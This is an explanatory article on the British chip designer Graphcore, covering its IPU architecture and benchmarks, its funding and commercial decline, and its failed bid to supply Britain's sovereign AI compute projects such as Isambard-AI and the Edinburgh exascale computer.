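# Graphcore and Britain's sovereign AI compute ambitions

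## How Graphcore's processor works, 2012 to 2022

Graphcore is a company in Bristol, England, that designs processors for artificial intelligence (AI). Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded it in 2016 to compete with Nvidia, the American firm whose chips do most of the world's AI work, and the Japanese group SoftBank bought it in 2024. Graphcore's chip was the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), which has more than a thousand small cores, each with its own memory. The company's history bears on how much of its AI computing power a middle-sized country needs to own, control or design, a question that British governments now treat as urgent.

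A chip handles an AI model as a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training sets those numbers from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer a query or carry out a task. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). Most of the individual multiplications do not depend on one another, so a processor can do thousands at once, and an AI chip uses most of its area to do so. An ordinary central processor (CPU) has a few complex cores and devotes much of its silicon to predicting what a program will do next, which is a poor use of space for a neural network.

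Graphics processing units (GPUs) were adopted for AI first, more or less by accident. They were designed for video games, which, like neural networks, require the same simple calculation on a great many numbers. Nvidia released CUDA, its software for programming GPUs to do other work, in 2007. In 2012 a neural network that researchers in Toronto had trained on two Nvidia gaming cards won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Other researchers bought the same cards, wrote their code in CUDA and designed models that ran well on them, all of which made the next GPU easier to sell. By 2026, when the UK government published its *UK AI Hardware Plan*, Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world.

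### Three meanings of sovereign compute

Because they depend on so few suppliers, governments now talk about "sovereign compute", meaning computing power that a country can count on. The term has at least three meanings. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) distinguish them by asking how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, which nation's companies own the data centres, and which nation's companies supply the chips. How sovereign a country appears depends a good deal on which question is used.

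Having computers located in the country is the easiest part of sovereign compute to achieve and to overrate. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. An operator can be subject to its home government's laws wherever the data centre is, and both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data they store abroad.

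The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) defines "sovereign AI compute" as machines that the public sector owns or allocates, so that ministers can direct them to national priorities or keep critical services running when the market is in trouble. It classes privately owned data centres in Britain as "domestic compute", and expects sovereign compute to be the smallest part of the country's total supply.

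Sovereignty can also mean having chips designed or made at home. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* uses "sovereign capability" in this sense, but it emphasises design and does not aim to replicate every part of the supply chain. Graphcore designed the IPU in Britain, while TSMC, the contract manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's leading GPUs, produced it in Taiwan. A stoppage there would have cut off supplies of both IPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. A British designer could offer the country some influence over what the firm built and whom it supplied, for as long as the firm stayed British.

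### The founders' four choices

In *Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down*, Toon (2026) dates the idea to a January 2012 lunch with Knowles at the Marlborough Tavern in Bath. They spent the next two years travelling to meet AI researchers, many of whom later invested, and two more assembling a team. They founded the company in July 2016.

Looking back, Toon lists four decisions about the chip. It would have a great many cores connected by a fast network. The cores would contain units for multiplying matrices, plus more general vector units for future kinds of model. The designers would fit as much memory onto the chip as they could. Programmers would describe their work as a graph, a map of calculations and the data passing between them, which gave the company its name.

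Toon also writes that many of these features have since appeared in GPUs and that Graphcore led the way. The dates make this doubtful for the matrix units. Nvidia launched its V100, a GPU with matrix units, in 2017, and Graphcore shipped its first chip to its first customer, Microsoft, in 2018. Graphcore's memory design was a clearer break from other processors. Processors usually keep most of their data in separate memory chips (DRAM), which are cheap and hold a lot but are slow to reach. Graphcore used SRAM, a fast type of memory that sits on the processor itself and takes up much of its area. This also saves a lot of energy. *Bundle Adjustment on a Graph Processor* (2020) puts the energy needed to read a byte at about one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) on the IPU, compared with hundreds of picojoules from external memory.

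### Inside the IPU

The IPU is built from tiles, each consisting of one core and its own memory. The first IPU had 1,216 tiles with 256 KiB each, or 304 MiB in all. These figures come from *Dissecting the Graphcore IPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (2019), by Jia, Tillman and colleagues at the American investment firm Citadel. A tile can read and write only its own memory. The chip has no shared memory and no cache, the small store in which other processors keep copies of recently used data. A tile's program and data must fit together in its 256 KiB.

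Every tile runs its own instructions, so one can sort a list while its neighbour multiplies matrices. Each tile also holds six threads (separate streams of instructions) and runs them in strict rotation. A read from the tile's memory takes six clock cycles, so the data arrives by the thread's next turn. Burchard, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Space Efficient Sequence Alignment for SRAM-Based Computing*, suggest treating the threads as independent cores that run at a sixth of the clock speed and never wait for memory. On that view, the second-generation IPU they used has 8,832 slow processors running at roughly 220 megahertz each.

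Data moves between tiles over the exchange, the network on the chip. Jia and colleagues had all the tiles send data to random destinations at once and measured a total of 7.7 terabytes per second (TB/s). A transfer between two tiles took up to 165 nanoseconds, while a read from local memory took less than four. Programming an IPU well therefore depends largely on placing data on the tile that will use it.

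Tiles cannot send data whenever they have some. The whole chip follows a cycle known as bulk synchronous parallel (BSP), a scheme for parallel computing from the 1980s, and Graphcore built support for it into the hardware:

1. Compute: every tile works on the data in its own memory.
2. Synchronise: tiles that have finished wait until all the others have finished too.
3. Exchange: the tiles pass data to one another along routes fixed beforehand, and the next round begins.

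The wait in the middle is there because the exchange runs to a timetable, and a timetable is no use unless every tile starts it at the same moment. Emami, Bourgeat and Larus (2024), in *Parendi*, worked out what this costs. They used IPUs to simulate the designs of other chips, with one BSP round for each tick of the simulated chip's clock, so that the number of ticks per second is

$$r = \frac{1}{t_{sync} + t_{comm} + t_{comp}}$$

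where the three times are those for synchronising, communicating and computing.

Synchronising takes a few hundred cycles on an IPU, against a few thousand on the 56-core server used for comparison. The delay still matters when tiles have little to do. With some forty instructions per tile in each round, going from 64 tiles to 5,888 (four chips) cut the speed by almost half. Communication is fast within a chip but far slower between chips, where the measured maximum was 107 gibibytes per second, about a seventieth of the on-chip figure. The slowest tile determines the computing time.

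Uneven loads can slow the processor considerably. *Rendering 3D Gaussians on a Graph Processor* (Fry, Alzugaray and colleagues, 2026) describes drawing three-dimensional scenes on an IPU by giving each tile its own patch of the screen. In the stage that moves pieces of the scene to the right patch, the average tile had 4.4 milliseconds of work and the busiest had 14.5. Exchanging the data took an average of only 0.07 milliseconds, so nearly all the lost time came from uneven loads.

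Graphcore's software, Poplar, compiles a programmer's graph of small programs, and the blocks of numbers they read and write, into code for each tile and a schedule of transfers. Programmers can also write in TensorFlow or PyTorch, the usual frameworks for AI work, and let Poplar produce the graph, as Toon (2020) explained in *Introducing 2nd Generation IPU Systems for AI at Scale*. The compiler must settle every transfer before the program starts, so an IPU tile can send and receive only what the compiler provided for, whereas a GPU thread can fetch any address in memory while it runs. Fry and colleagues could not know in advance which tile each piece of a scene would need to reach, so they had to pass the pieces from neighbour to neighbour until they got there.

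### Which work suits which chip

A GPU does the opposite on most of these points. Its threads run in groups called warps, and all the threads in a warp carry out the same instruction at the same time on different data. When a program branches and threads in the same warp need to take different paths, the GPU loses time. It keeps most of its data in large external memory and hides the delay by holding more warps than it can run at once, switching to another whenever one is waiting. Reads are fastest when the threads of a warp read neighbouring addresses. GPUs therefore work well on highly regular tasks, such as multiplying large matrices.

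The IPU doesn't slow down when its threads take different paths through a program or read from scattered addresses. It should therefore do better on irregular work, such as programs full of branches, or sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero and a chip can save time by skipping them. Research supports this, within limits. Burchard and colleagues compared DNA and protein sequences using an algorithm that abandons unpromising matches early, so comparisons take varying amounts of time. Their IPU version ran ten times faster than a leading GPU version. Emami and colleagues simulated large chip designs on the IPU an average of 2.8 times faster than the fastest conventional simulator running on big servers. But researchers rewrote these scientific programs by hand for the IPU, and Burchard and colleagues had to devise a version of their algorithm that used up to 55 times less memory before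 it would fit.

The IPU's speed depends on the data fitting in the chip's own memory. A GPU of 2019 could carry 32 GiB of external memory, about a hundred times what the first IPU held. Graphcore preferred to compare speeds, and its 2023 slides listed about 65 TB/s for its latest IPU's memory and 2 TB/s for that of Nvidia's A100. Both figures are fair, but the first is for memory on the chip and the second is for the much larger memory outside it. The A100 also has fast on-chip memory, but less than the IPU.

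### Citadel's measurements

The Citadel study of December 2019 remains the most thorough outside examination of the first IPU. Jia and colleagues tested a server with eight Graphcore boards, each carrying two IPUs at 1.6 gigahertz, using version 1.0.49 of the Poplar software. Graphcore lent them the machine and reviewed the text for mistakes and omissions. Citadel paid for the research and took no money from Graphcore, though by July 2020 Toon was naming Citadel as a user of Graphcore's systems. The study was therefore not fully independent, but these ties don't discredit its measurements, several of which are unfavourable to Graphcore.

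Its method was to write very small programs that each tested one thing. The six-cycle delay for reading local memory stayed the same regardless of the access pattern or how many tiles were busy. The tile memories had a combined nominal bandwidth of 45 TB/s, with a theoretical limit of 31.1 TB/s for reading alone. The team reached 30.7 TB/s with code written by hand in assembly language, the processor's own instructions, and 7.6 TB/s with a plain C++ loop.

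Jia and colleagues compared the IPU with Nvidia's V100 on matrix multiplication, using each company's own software library. In single precision, where every number takes 32 bits, the IPU was faster, at 18.9 trillion operations per second (TFlops) against 15.5. In mixed precision, which multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the results in 32 bits, the two chips had almost the same theoretical peak, 124.5 TFlops for the IPU and 125 for the V100, but the V100 reached 90.0 and the IPU 58.9. Jia and colleagues declined to name a winner because the IPU did slightly more work per watt of rated power. That seems generous to the IPU, since Nvidia had built the V100's matrix units for mixed precision and the V100 was about 50% faster in that format. The V100 could also multiply far larger matrices, with about 72,000 numbers on a side against the IPU's limit of 2,688. However, Graphcore's library was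 new, and the IPU was running at only 47% of its peak, which left room for better software to make it faster.

The team also tested convolutions, the main operation in image-recognition networks. On one layer of a network called ResNeXt, the IPU was 705 times faster than the V100. ResNeXt splits its convolutions into many small groups, which left the V100 almost idle, at 0.04 TFlops. On older networks the two chips were closer in speed, and the V100 was faster on many of the heavier layers. Jia and colleagues explained that people had designed the older networks with GPUs in mind. A new company with a different chip therefore needed researchers to take up models that ran badly on the hardware they already owned.

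### The second and third chips

Graphcore announced its second IPU, the GC200, in July 2020 and its third, Bow, in March 2022. The table's figures for the first IPU come from Jia and colleagues. For the later two, the clock speeds and bandwidths come from Burchard and colleagues, and the peak speeds come from Graphcore's announcements.

| | First IPU | GC200 | Bow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2018 (first shipment) | 2020 | 2022 |
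| Tiles | 1,216 | 1,472 | 1,472 |
| Memory per tile | 256 KiB | 624 KB | 624 KB |
| Memory on chip | 304 MiB | about 900 MB | about 900 MB |
| Clock | 1.6 GHz (test system) | 1.33 GHz | 1.85 GHz |
| Memory bandwidth | 45 TB/s | 46.9 TB/s | 65.2 TB/s |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic | 124.5 TFlops | 250 TFlops | 350 TFlops |

The GC200 was the bigger step. TSMC made the first IPU on its 16-nanometre process and the GC200 at 7 nanometres, as eeNews Europe reported in *AI processor is world's most advanced*, and the smaller transistors gave Graphcore room to triple the memory. Graphcore sold the chips in flat server boxes of four, with up to 450 GB of ordinary DRAM for larger models. Toon advertised a bandwidth of 180 TB/s for each box, which is roughly the combined bandwidth of the four chips' own memories. The IPUs could reach the DRAM at only about 20 GB/s, according to Burchard and colleagues,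 who judged it too slow for most computations.

Bow was the same design at a higher clock speed. TSMC bonded a second wafer, which held only power-delivery components, to the processor wafer, and the steadier power supply let the cores run faster. In *The WoW Factor*, Toon and Knowles (2022) promised up to 40% more performance at the same price, with no changes to customers' software. The increase in clock speed, from 1.33 to 1.85 gigahertz, accounts for practically all of that gain. The memory stayed at about 900 MB, while the largest language models already needed hundreds of gigabytes.

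## Funding, competition with Nvidia and weak sales, 2016 to 2023

Designing a large processor takes years of spending before there is anything to sell, so Graphcore relied on venture capital from the start. The venture arm of Robert Bosch, the German engineering group, led the first round of $30 million in October 2016, and Samsung's Catalyst Fund also invested, according to Amadeus Capital Partners' *Graphcore secures $30m to accelerate artificial intelligence* (2016).

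Atomico, a London venture firm, led a second round of $30 million in July 2017. Several well-known AI researchers also invested, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. Their backing gave the company credibility but did not commit DeepMind or OpenAI to buying its chips. In *Big names in machine intelligence join Graphcore’s new $30 million funding round*, Toon (2017) promised performance 10 to 100 times better than anything rivals had released or proposed. Citadel later tested the first IPU and found gains of that size only in unusual cases.

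Sequoia Capital, a Californian firm and early Nvidia investor, invested $50 million in Graphcore in November 2017. Toon (2017) writes in *Graphcore and Sequoia Capital partner for growth* that Sequoia had asked prospective customers about AI hardware, and that those customers thought existing processors would not meet their future needs. Graphcore had hoped for a $1 billion valuation that autumn but fell short, according to a Bloomberg report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Machine learning startup Graphcore raises $50M in round led by Sequoia Capital* (2017). In December 2018, Atomico and the Belgian investor Sofina led a $200 million round, which Microsoft and BMW's venture fund joined. Orrick (2018), the law firm that advised Graphcore, put the new valuation at $1.7 billion.

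Graphcore's last big funding round came in December 2020, when the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Canadian fund, led a $222 million investment that valued the company at $2.77 billion. According to Ontario Teachers' announcement, *Graphcore raises $222 million in Series E Funding Round*, the company had raised more than $710 million in total and expected to hold over $440 million in cash. XPU.pub's *SoftBank Acquires Beleaguered Graphcore* puts revenue at $10 million in 2019 and less in the years that followed, so investors had valued the company at nearly 280 times its best year of sales.

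### Microsoft and the other customers

Microsoft was an investor in Graphcore and its most important customer. In November 2019 it began offering IPUs in preview on Azure, its cloud computing service, becoming the first large public cloud company to do so, according to AIwire's *Microsoft Azure Adds Graphcore’s IPU* (2019). The two companies had by then collaborated closely for more than two years, according to Toon's *Microsoft and Graphcore collaborate to accelerate Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They announced that one server with eight Graphcore boards had trained BERT, a Google language model, in 56 hours. By July 2020 Graphcore's users also included Citadel.

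Being available on Azure made Graphcore's chips more visible, but a cloud company buys only as many chips as it expects its own customers to rent. In October 2022 The Times reported that Microsoft's supply deal with Graphcore had ended, a report repeated in UKTN's *Graphcore loses Microsoft deal as key investors write down stake value* (2022). The deal may have ended much earlier. Asia Business Daily's *NVIDIA Rival Collapsed* (2023) dates the break to the end of 2020 and adds that Microsoft turned to developing its own chips. If that is right, Graphcore lost its most important customer at about the time it closed its largest funding round. The sales figures fit the earlier date, since revenue halved from $10 million in 2019 to $5 million in 2021.

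Losing Microsoft to an in-house project was worse for Graphcore than losing it to Nvidia would have been. Only a handful of companies buy AI chips in very large numbers, and the big cloud providers among them were designing their own. These providers were the buyers with the engineers to adapt their software to an unfamiliar processor, but they had the least need for a small supplier like Graphcore.

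### The 2022 accounts

In 2022 Graphcore's revenue fell 46% to $2.7 million and its pre-tax loss grew 11% to $204.6 million, according to accounts filed in October 2023. The data-centre trade publication DCD reported that the company had cut its workforce by 21% to 494 and closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea. Early in 2023 Meta took over Graphcore's AI networking team.

Graphcore was also running out of cash. Bloomberg Law's *UK’s Nvidia Rival, Graphcore, Needs Funds After Loss Widens* (2023) reports cash and short-term investments of $157 million at the end of 2022, down from the $440 million or more that Graphcore had expected to hold two years before. At the 2022 rate of loss, that would last about nine months. Graphcore warned of "material uncertainty" over whether it could keep trading unless it found new money by May 2024. Clarke's *Could SoftBank, OpenAI buy lossmaking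 Graphcore?* gives the deadline in the accounts as the third quarter of 2023, but that quarter had ended before Graphcore filed them.

Baillie Gifford, the Edinburgh fund manager, cut the value of a $16.6 million stake in Graphcore to $11.9 million during 2022, and Sequoia wrote its stake down to zero in 2023.

In November 2023 Graphcore stopped selling in China and laid off most of its staff there, citing new American export controls, which can apply to foreign chips made with American technology. A month earlier Toon had told a conference that China brought in "maybe 20 to 25%" of the business, according to AJOT, a trade news site. A quarter of 2022's revenue is less than $700,000, against a loss of more than $200 million. The greater loss was in potential sales, because American rules had already restricted Nvidia's sales in China and Toon had hoped to sell to the customers Nvidia could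 no longer supply.

### Was demand weak?

Graphcore blamed its poor results on the wider economy. UKTN's *Bristol chip firm Graphcore seeks new investment as losses widen* (2023) reports that the company cited "softer demand for hardware sales" and expected its cloud computing business to overtake its hardware sales. Techzine quotes a more specific explanation, "lower hardware sales to key strategic customers".

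Technology companies cut their spending in 2022, which may explain part of that year's fall in Graphcore's revenue. But revenue had already halved before the downturn, and the company was still struggling in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT had set off a rush for AI chips. Buyers were choosing Nvidia's. One investor told The Times that people wanted Nvidia's technology "because it's the safe bet".

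### The cost of leaving CUDA

Most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which hands each operation to a library of routines that engineers have tuned for Nvidia's GPUs over many years. A rival chipmaker has to supply its own version of that library, but this doesn't replace the parts of research code that work only with CUDA, such as a hand-written routine for a slow step or a package maintained by someone else. A team that changes chips has to replace these parts and then check that the model still learns as well as before. It must repeat some of this work whenever a useful new technique appears, because new techniques are usually implemented on Nvidia's chips first.

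John, Nassyr and colleagues met these problems at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany while building CARAML, a set of tests for AI hardware that they describe in *Performance and Power* (2024). They could test GPUs from Nvidia and its rival AMD with the same basic code, but the IPU needed a separate codebase, which made it hard to keep the settings comparable. Even AMD's chips got some optimisations late, including flash attention, a faster way of computing the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. Graphcore was further behind because its software had less support from outside developers than either make of GPU.

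Graphcore had accepted this drawback deliberately. Knowles told DCD that the company had designed the IPU "with a mandate not to look like GPUs", because the world did not need another Nvidia. His reasoning was sound as engineering, since a small company that copied the GPU would have competed with Nvidia at what Nvidia did best. But the unfamiliar design meant that every customer had to do extra work before finding out whether the IPU was any better, and DCD reported that many developers decided against it.

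The work needed to move a machine-learning model to Graphcore's IPU depended on the model. Graphcore (2023) described moving a small weather model with a handful of code changes, after which one IPU trained it five times faster than an Nvidia A100. The company chose this example itself, but its account is plausible for a model that fits on one chip. Le, He and colleagues (2024), in *Insight Gained from Migrating a Machine Learning Model to Intelligence Processing Units*, also found most of the changes quick to make when they moved a battery-research model at Texas A&M University. The exception was dividing the model among several IPUs, which they had to do because it did not fit on one. They had to group its layers into blocks by hand and balance the memory and computing time of each block, which took a good understanding of every part of the model.

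### Too little memory for language models

The size of the IPU's memory was a harder limit than its software, and simple arithmetic shows how hard. A language model with 7 billion parameters, small by the standards of 2023, takes up two bytes for each parameter in the usual 16-bit format:

$$7 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 14 \text{ GB}, \qquad \frac{14 \text{ GB}}{0.9 \text{ GB}} \approx 15.6$$

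The parameters alone would fill 16 IPUs, leaving almost no room for the program or the data passing through it. One Nvidia H100 with 80 GB of memory can hold them and have 66 GB free.

The DRAM in Graphcore's server boxes was too slow to help. To generate each token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, a chip has to read nearly all the model's parameters. At the DRAM's roughly 20 GB/s, reading 14 GB of parameters takes 0.7 seconds. An A100 with 2 TB/s memory needs about 0.007 seconds.

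A buyer willing to use more than sixteen IPUs, however, could keep the whole model in on-chip memory, and each Bow chip could read its share about thirty times faster than an A100 reads its external memory. Le and colleagues ran LLaMa2-7B, Meta's model of this size, on Bow IPUs, and its output rose almost in proportion to the number of chips. The design could therefore serve a language model quickly, if the speed justified the price of so many processors.

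Training needs much more memory than inference. A common method keeps about 16 bytes for every parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages that steady the adjustments. At that rate, an IPU with 0.9 GB has room for about 56 million parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters would need 112 GB, which would take about 125 IPUs but only two 80 GB GPUs. Both counts exclude the intermediate results that a chip must also store during training.

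Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DABench-LLM*, found the limit by experiment. They trained pieces of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Bow IPUs at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. As they added layers, speed rose up to four layers and then levelled off, while memory use kept rising linearly until the run failed at ten layers, or around 70 million parameters. This is close to the estimate of 56 million, although the higher figure suggests that their set-up used fewer than 16 bytes per parameter. They also placed the model's vocabulary table on a separate IPU, so training even a small language model took at least two chips.

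When a model fit in memory, the IPU used its arithmetic units well, reaching 41% of its theoretical peak. Chips from Cerebras and SambaNova, two American companies that had also departed from the GPU design, reached about 20% and 18.2%. Hu and colleagues decline to rank the three because a fair comparison would be too difficult. Each percentage is a share of that chip's own capacity, so a higher one does not necessarily mean a faster chip. But the 41% is evidence against the idea that the IPU's cores were badly designed for language models. The cores were mostly waiting for data, and Hu and colleagues recommend more bandwidth and better ways of moving parts of a model in and out of memory.

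Spreading a model across more chips also created a bottleneck. Graphcore placed successive layers on successive IPUs and passed the data from one to the next, so the chip with the most layers limited throughput. When Hu and colleagues went from 30 layers to 48 on 16 IPUs, throughput fell by about a third.

### Tests against Nvidia's GPUs

The results of such tests depend a good deal on who prepares the code. In MLPerf, the industry's standard competition, each manufacturer adapts the test programs to its own chips and tunes them, and the organisers measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. MLPerf therefore gives a good idea of what a chip can do when its maker's engineers tune the code. John and colleagues, by contrast, designed CARAML to measure the performance a user gets with few changes to the code.

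They had four second-generation IPUs, the GC200, which was too few for the standard version of GPT-2 in Graphcore's example code. They trained a smaller, 117-million-parameter model split across all four and got at most 193 tokens per second. Nvidia's GH200, a newer and much larger processor, reached 47,505 tokens per second on an 800-million-parameter model.

The IPU figure in that comparison is hard to believe. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so 193 tokens per second amounts to 0.14 TFlops, on four chips with a combined peak of 1,000 TFlops. Hu and colleagues measured between 91 and 143 TFlops on a single Bow, which has the same design and a faster clock. John and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the idle time that comes with splitting a model into stages, but idle time could hardly explain a gap that large. A mistake in the set-up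 or the units seems more likely. The test is still good evidence that the model had to be spread over four chips, but it is a poor measure of their speed.

The IPU did better with images. John and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on one GC200 at about 1,890 images per second. A pass through 1.28 million images used 31.5 watt-hours, and they judged the chip's energy efficiency very promising compared with that of the GPUs. Larger batches hardly changed the speed, because the chip could hold only 16 images at a time. The timings also exclude compiling the model, which took Poplar nearly an hour. That delay matters little before a week of training, but it slows down researchers who want to test small changes.

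Le and colleagues made the cleanest comparison because they ran the same model on both kinds of chip. The model was a convolutional network that uses 256-by-256-pixel microscope images to predict how well ions move through a battery's cathode.

| Hardware | Images per second |
|---|---|
| 1 A100 | 304 |
| 2 A100s | 567 |
| 4 A100s | 1,077 |
| 2 Bow IPUs | 289 |
| 4 Bow IPUs | 435 |
| 8 Bow IPUs | 720 |
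| 16 Bow IPUs | 1,117 |

Le and colleagues call the two platforms comparable and the IPU a viable alternative. But two IPUs did slightly less work than one A100, and it took nearly 16 IPUs to match four A100s. Graphcore's newest chip, the 2022 Bow, was competing with a 2020 GPU that Nvidia was about to replace. A low enough price could have made up for this, but Le and colleagues do not compare costs.

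### Money and timing

Jon Peddie Research, a firm of graphics-industry analysts, argues instead that Graphcore had a good chip design but lacked the money to build the distribution and developer community needed to sell it. This seems partly right, since Nvidia's CUDA software had a head start of more than ten years, and a company with a few hundred employees could not write and maintain everything that Nvidia and its users had produced.

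Graphcore had ample cash when its sales began to fail. It held more than $440 million at the start of 2021 and spent most of it over the next two years while revenue shrank. More money would have paid for more programmers, who could have made Poplar easier to use, but a large language model still would not have fit in 900 MB of memory.

Timing explains more, mainly because of that memory. The founders settled on their design when image-recognition networks were the leading use of AI. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, which take up about 50 MB, so the first IPU could hold them several times over. Language models then grew faster than chip designers could add memory. The larger version of BERT had 340 million parameters in 2018, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 500 times as many. Graphcore tripled the memory on its chip over the same two years, but GPT-3's parameters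 would still have filled nearly 390 of the new chips.

A single GPU could not hold GPT-3 either, but a few together could, and engineers already knew how to divide a model among GPUs. Graphcore had bet that future models would be irregular and sparse, which would have suited its independent cores. The models that succeeded were very large and relied mostly on regular matrix multiplication, which GPUs do best. Graphcore's bet was reasonable in 2017, and several of the best-informed people in the field had backed it with their own money.

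Money became decisive at the end. Knowles told DCD that Graphcore had decided to stop selling hardware and run its own AI cloud, so that customers would not have to buy an unfamiliar machine. Graphcore would have to buy and house the machines itself, so it needed more capital just as investors were losing faith. According to XPU.pub, Sequoia's write-down discouraged others from investing. By November 2023, Graphcore had announced no new funding.

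## The appeal for state orders and the sale to SoftBank, 2023 and 2024

The British government was one of the few customers that might have bought Graphcore's chips for reasons other than speed and price. In March 2023, while the company was running short of cash, ministers announced about £900 million for large computers. A quarter of that went to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, but press reports sometimes treated the full amount as the budget of a single machine. The IET, a British engineering institution, wrote that a £900 million investment had backed Isambard-AI.

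### Two projects in one budget

The money was for an exascale computer and the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a set of supercomputers for AI work. The exascale computer would do a billion billion calculations per second, and scientists would use it largely for simulations of things like the climate and new materials. The UK Government's *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science*, issued the day after the Budget, lists both projects. The Budget was less clear, and Coveney, in *The UK’s lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute*, wondered whether ministers meant a separate AI scheme or just an exascale machine that would also suit AI.

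Both ideas came from the UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google. His panel found that British researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs. It recommended at least 3,000 "top-spec" AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI) for immediate use, and an exascale machine built in two phases by 2026.

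A year later the minister Andrew Griffith gave a breakdown, which Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2024) reproduces. Of the £900 million, £300 million was going to the AIRR, for Isambard-AI and a smaller machine in Cambridge called Dawn. Bristol's part of the £300 million was £225 million, according to HPE's *UK Government invests £225m to create UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* (2023). Griffith's breakdown would leave £600 million for the exascale computer, although the figure in later announcements was £800 million.

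Isambard-AI's makers advertise more than 21 exaflops, measured in 8-bit arithmetic. Exascale machines are ranked on 64-bit arithmetic, and at that precision Isambard-AI reaches about a quarter of an exaflop. The difference mattered to Graphcore because the IPU's arithmetic units handle only 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. IPUs could have formed an AI section of an exascale computer but would have added nothing to its official speed, so the AIRR was the more natural customer.

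### Toon's letter to the prime minister

Toon wrote to Rishi Sunak on 31 March 2023, two weeks after the Budget. In his *Open letter to the UK Prime Minister on investment in Exascale compute* (Toon, 2023), he asked the government to reserve "a large percentage" of the computing budget for British technology companies, without giving a figure. He also wanted British AI chips to be used alongside CPUs and GPUs in the new machines. He urged Sunak to resist large foreign companies that were "trying to edge-out our UK companies".

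Toon's main accusation was that Nvidia supplied GPUs cheaply to British researchers to get them used to the chips, which shut out other suppliers and steered AI research towards methods that suit GPUs. He offered no prices or examples. The claim about research methods is plausible, since Citadel's tests had shown how well older neural networks suited the GPU. But cheap GPUs also benefited the researchers and their funders, which made the argument awkward to put to a finance-minded prime minister.

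Toon pointed out that public laboratories in the United States, Germany and South Korea already used IPUs, and said he had seen no sign that Britain meant to follow. He did not mention the Hartree Centre, a publicly funded computing centre in the north of England. Its *A new collaboration for industry engagement with exascale computing* (2022) announced that the centre's researchers would use IPUs through a cloud service, and that its parent body would explore further work with Graphcore on Britain's exascale plans. The British state had therefore tried the IPU, though on a small scale.

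The letter ended with an offer. Graphcore would reserve up to 3,000 IPUs for the project in a data centre in South Wales, where they were "installed and ready to go". Toon named no price. The number matched the review's minimum of 3,000 accelerators, but the two were far from equivalent. Using the earlier figure of about 16 bytes per parameter for training, the on-chip memory of all 3,000 IPUs together could have held

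$$3{,}000 \times 0.9 \text{ GB} = 2.7 \text{ TB}, \qquad \frac{2.7 \times 10^{12}}{16} \approx 169 \text{ billion parameters}$$

This is slightly less than GPT-3 needed in 2020, before counting any intermediate results. The review's comparison was with BLOOM, a model of about GPT-3's size that French researchers had trained on 384 A100s. The South Wales machines could have been useful straight away for smaller models, at a time when British researchers were queuing for GPUs. The offer also suggests that the chips were selling poorly, since Graphcore had thousands to spare.

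Startups Magazine reported that Toon had already warned of "tech colonisation" by American companies. It also reported that Graphcore's investors were pressing the company to consider moving to the United States for the chip subsidies there, though the letter did not threaten a move.

### The chips for Isambard-AI

The government seems to have given no public answer. TechCrunch's *SoftBank acquires UK AI chipmaker Graphcore* (2024) says that the government ignored Toon's plea when planning the exascale computer, but no one had chosen chips for that computer. The order Graphcore missed was for the AIRR, whose largest machine was built in Bristol, where Graphcore is based, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 processors.

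*Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes how the University of Bristol came to host the supercomputer of that name. At the start of July 2023 officials asked supercomputing centres whether any could provide space, power and support for a large AI machine within twelve months. Bristol could, because it was already installing another supercomputer, Isambard 3, with Nvidia processors in a prefabricated data centre. In mid-July it proposed a machine with 3,000 GPUs. The government announced the award on 13 September and asked for the largest system that the site's five megawatts could run. HPE, an American computer maker, won the contract in mid-October.

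The proposal was already for GPUs three months before HPE won the contract. Graphcore would have struggled to meet the specification anyway. It called for at least 3,000 AI processors with "mature software stacks" that could keep up with fast-changing frameworks and large language models. The designers expected many users to come from GPU clouds. They also had about a year to turn an empty car park into a working machine, which left no time to teach several thousand researchers a new way to program.

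Intel also supplied chips for the AIRR. Dawn, the Cambridge machine, has around 1,000 of its GPUs. The government had chosen a second supplier besides Nvidia, as Toon wanted, but it was also a large American company that made GPUs.

### Edinburgh's exascale computer

The exascale project moved more slowly. In October 2023 ministers named Edinburgh as the preferred site. UKRI, the public research funder, said in *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* that it intended to appoint a preferred bidder to install the first part in 2025. Graphcore had warned that it needed new money by May 2024. Even if the project had kept to its timetable and chosen IPUs, the order would probably have come too late.

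Labour won the July 2024 general election and shelved the project in August. City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reports that the cut covered £800 million for Edinburgh and £500 million in extra funding for the AIRR. The £300 million for Isambard-AI and Dawn was not cut. Edinburgh had already built a £31 million facility for the machine, according to Times Higher Education. In September UKRI described the project as "paused, not cancelled".

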